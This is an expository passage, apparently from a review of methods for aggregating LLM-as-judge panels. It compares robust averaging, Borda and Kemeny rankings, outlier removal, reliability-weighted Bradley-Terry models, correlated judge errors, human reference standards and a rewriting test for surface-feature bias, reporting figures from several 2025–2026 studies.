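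They tested this on panels of three judges drawn from the 13, after replacing a share of the individual scores with planted errors. When 30% of the scores were random extremes, the geometric median of one panel of small models had an error of 1.18 points against the reference scores, compared with 1.45 for the plain average. When 40% were far outside the scale, another panel's error was about 9 with the geometric median and 4,951 with the plain average. The two methods performed similarly when the planted errors were zeros or inverted scores. With no planted errors, the geometric median was 0.9% worse in the median case and 6.4% worse at most. The lowest rate of planted errors was 10%, well above the average natural failure rates, so the gain in ordinary use is probably much smaller.

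### Why a ranking limits the damage

The error of 4,951 occurred on a benchmark scored from 0 to 4. Rejecting scores outside that range would have prevented it, because a single judge out of three could then have shifted the average by at most 4/3 points.

Rankings limit how far one ballot can move a result, however badly the judge failed, so adding judges dilutes the error. Suppose two judges each give X a 4 and Y a 3, while a broken judge gives X a 2 and Y 400. Averaging the scores puts Y ahead, 135 to 3.3. If the organiser turns each judge's scores into a ballot, the broken judge contributes only one vote for Y, and X wins by two votes to one under both Borda and Kemeny. A group of outliers can still overturn a ranking, as the targeted ballots did to Borda when they made up 8.4% of the electorate.

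A model that fails while ranking may also leave items out. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) applies Borda, Copeland's rule and Kemeny to language models' rankings of one another. It also compares Kemeny with a rule that maximises the total Kendall correlation. The two rules give the same result on complete ballots, but Kemeny is more robust when ballots are incomplete.

### Dropping the judge that agrees least

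Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested removal on 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten models that rated summaries, chatbot replies and translations on several scales. One method dropped the judge that agreed least with the others and averaged the rest. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings across all the texts.

| Method | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Translations |
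|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five judges | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Highest and lowest rating of each text dropped | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.438 |
| Least-agreeing judge dropped | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.437 |
| Judges weighted by agreement | 0.556 | 0.709 | 0.436 |
| Only the most-agreeing judge kept | 0.560 | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Ahn's model | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others beat the plain average on all three benchmarks, even on samples of only 50 texts, but never by more than 0.020. It was also slightly better than weighting judges by agreement. Keeping only the judge that agreed most was worse than the plain average on two of the three benchmarks.

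Ahn's own model keeps every judge and estimates how lenient each one is and how sharply its ratings respond to quality. It had the highest correlation on every full dataset, but on samples of 50 translations, dropping a judge did slightly better (0.452 against 0.450).

These judges produced scores, but the Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the texts. Sorting texts by average score resembles a Borda count in which judges choose how many points separate neighbouring items. A judge with unusual gaps between scores has less influence under a standard Borda count, so dropping that judge would probably improve the result less. The experiment did not test Kemeny aggregation.

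### Learning reliability while ranking

Other studies ask judges to compare texts in pairs and fit a judge-aware Bradley-Terry model, which treats reliability the way Shejole and colleagues do for crowd workers. If one text is better by 1 unit, a judge with reliability 2 prefers it 88% of the time and a judge with reliability 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. The method finds the text qualities and judge reliabilities that make the observed verdicts most probable, and it needs no human labels.

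When every judge compares every pair, the model ranks items by a weighted Borda count, that is, by their wins weighted by the judges' reliabilities. This is because, at the best fit, each item's weighted wins equal the total the model predicts, and that total rises with the item's quality. If the reliabilities are all equal, the ranking is the same as in a plain Borda count.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that reversing the ranking and the sign of every judge's reliability leaves the probabilities unchanged. They exclude this reversed solution by requiring positive reliabilities, so that a higher value always means a judge is more sensitive to differences in quality. A judge whose preferences run opposite to quality can then only get a weight near zero, which amounts to removal. In one dataset,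 they excluded a judge whose estimated reliability was about zero, because it made the calculation unstable.

Ten judges ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. With the judges weighted, the ranking's Spearman correlation with one based on human votes was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. For 20 items, these correlations correspond to sums of squared rank differences of 6 and 40. Three swaps of neighbouring chatbots would produce a sum of 6. The weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched the consensus at the time, but its estimated quality was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, with confidence intervals extending about 0.2 on either side.

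Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a similar model, which also outputs a ranking, with eight small open-weight judges that gave a probability for every pair. Learning the judges' reliabilities raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505 on summaries and from 0.585 to 0.598 on chatbot replies. Since the judges compared every pair, this is in effect the gain from using weighted instead of plain Borda. But the best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on summaries by itself. Ahn found gains of 0.011 to 0.015 from the same kind of model on summaries and chatbot replies, and a loss of 0.010 on the full set of translations.

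The learned reliabilities measure a judge's consistency better than its accuracy. On the summaries, Qian and colleagues report that a judge's reliability has a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely its verdicts form cycles and 0.72 with its agreement with humans. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer summary would never produce a cycle.

### Nine judges with two votes

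All these methods rely on judges' errors being at least partly independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven developers. If k judges' errors have an average correlation r, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Acharya and colleagues used the same formula to justify panels of three.

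In three of Kohli's datasets, the judge decides what follows from a short text, and the right label is the majority answer of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers on 1,000 items from each dataset. Dawid-Skene is a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Dawid-Skene | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
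|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

On the last three datasets, the best single judge beat every method Kohli tried for combining the judges, including weighting based on the correct answers. On MNLI, inferring reliability from agreement did worse than a simple majority, because judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so appear reliable. Such shared errors weaken the link between disparity and accuracy. An organiser needs some human labels to identify the best judge, but those labels would have been of little use for weighting the panel.

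Kohli also removed each judge in turn on MNLI. The panel's accuracy rose in six of the nine cases, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout, but its errors often matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Scout's errors were the least like the others', and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Most of these changes amount to fewer than ten of the 1,000 items, so they are weak evidence about any one judge. They suggest, though, that a judge of middling accuracy with unusual errors can help a panel more than a better judge whose errors match the others'.

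Newer models also cluster. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges chose between chatbot answers containing advertising. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed more with one another than with the other three judges, so a filter based on disparity would tend to remove those three. The majority vote of all eight matched human preferences less often than one small model trained on such preferences did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which studies scores, estimates that even an unlimited panel of its judges would stay slightly further from the human raters than those raters are from one another.

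Kohli's judges produced labels and pairwise preferences. The RewardBench result applies most directly to Kemeny aggregation, which is built from pairwise majorities. If the judges' votes on each pair carry only two votes' worth of information, an eight-to-one majority is much weaker evidence than it appears.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, had five judges each decide about 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems, then compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes. The two best judges each had 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, two others each had 6, and the worst had 15. The ranking from majority votes had 4 wrong pairs, so majority voting avoided most of the worst judge's errors but was still less accurate than the two best judges. Two low-cost models agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic, so size would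 not have identified the good judges.

### Experts and crowdworkers as the standard

Human labels are a less certain standard than a count of dots. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 by three experts and five crowdworkers on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. One language model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average rating, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Replacing a model of half a billion parameters with one 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the average correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

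One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings as badly as the model did, so the experts and the crowdworkers seem to have judged different things.

If all eight people formed a single panel, an expert's average correlation with the other seven would be between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the quality rated, and a crowdworker's would be about 0.29, according to a new calculation from Narayanan's figures. A filter that removes the voters who agree least with the others would remove the experts first. If the panel instead had five experts and three crowdworkers, the filter would remove the crowdworkers first.

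Narayanan does not claim that either group is right, and the groups worked differently, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. But the experts' ratings are far more useful for ranking the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. The choice of system explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance. Narayanan studied scores, but switching from Borda to Kemeny would not solve this problem, because either rule still requires deciding whose ballots to count. Ahn measures gains on summaries by agreement with the experts.

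### Testing judges with rewritten texts

Judges may agree because a text is good or because they all like long answers and neat formatting. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot always show which is the reason. In the paper's simplified model, quality and a surface feature both affect the judges' scores, and swapping their roles leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so collecting more scores does not help.

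Their method gets the missing information from rewriting:

1. Make versions of some texts that differ in length, formatting or order of presentation but keep the content.
2. Have the same judges score the originals and the rewrites, and record how much each score changes.
3. Shrink the part of the judges' scores that follows the same pattern as these changes.
4. Choose weights for the judges that make the combined score vary a lot between texts but little between a text and its rewrite.

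Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, their method's error was on average 7.4% lower than that of the best existing method for each dataset. Most of this average came from one dataset, where error fell by 26.8%. On the other five it fell by 2.5% to 4.9%. On the six datasets with labels or pairwise preferences, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on average and by up to 5.3, but fell by 0.8 on one dataset. Making the rewrites requires no human labels, but they used a labelled validation set to choose the kinds of rewrite and tune the method.

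Judges whose scores changed more under rewriting tended to agree less with the human labels, although the strength of this link varied between datasets. Rewriting can therefore give evidence about an outlier that disparity cannot. If most of a panel rewards length, a judge that ignores length will look like the outlier, but its scores will stay steady when a text grows longer. The test works only if the rewrite preserves quality, which a change in length may not do, since a shorter answer is sometimes better.

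VoirDire is a form of weighting and does not produce full rankings. An organiser could adapt the test to Borda or Kemeny by asking a judge to rank the same items twice, with one item padded the second time, and checking whether that item moves up the ranking.
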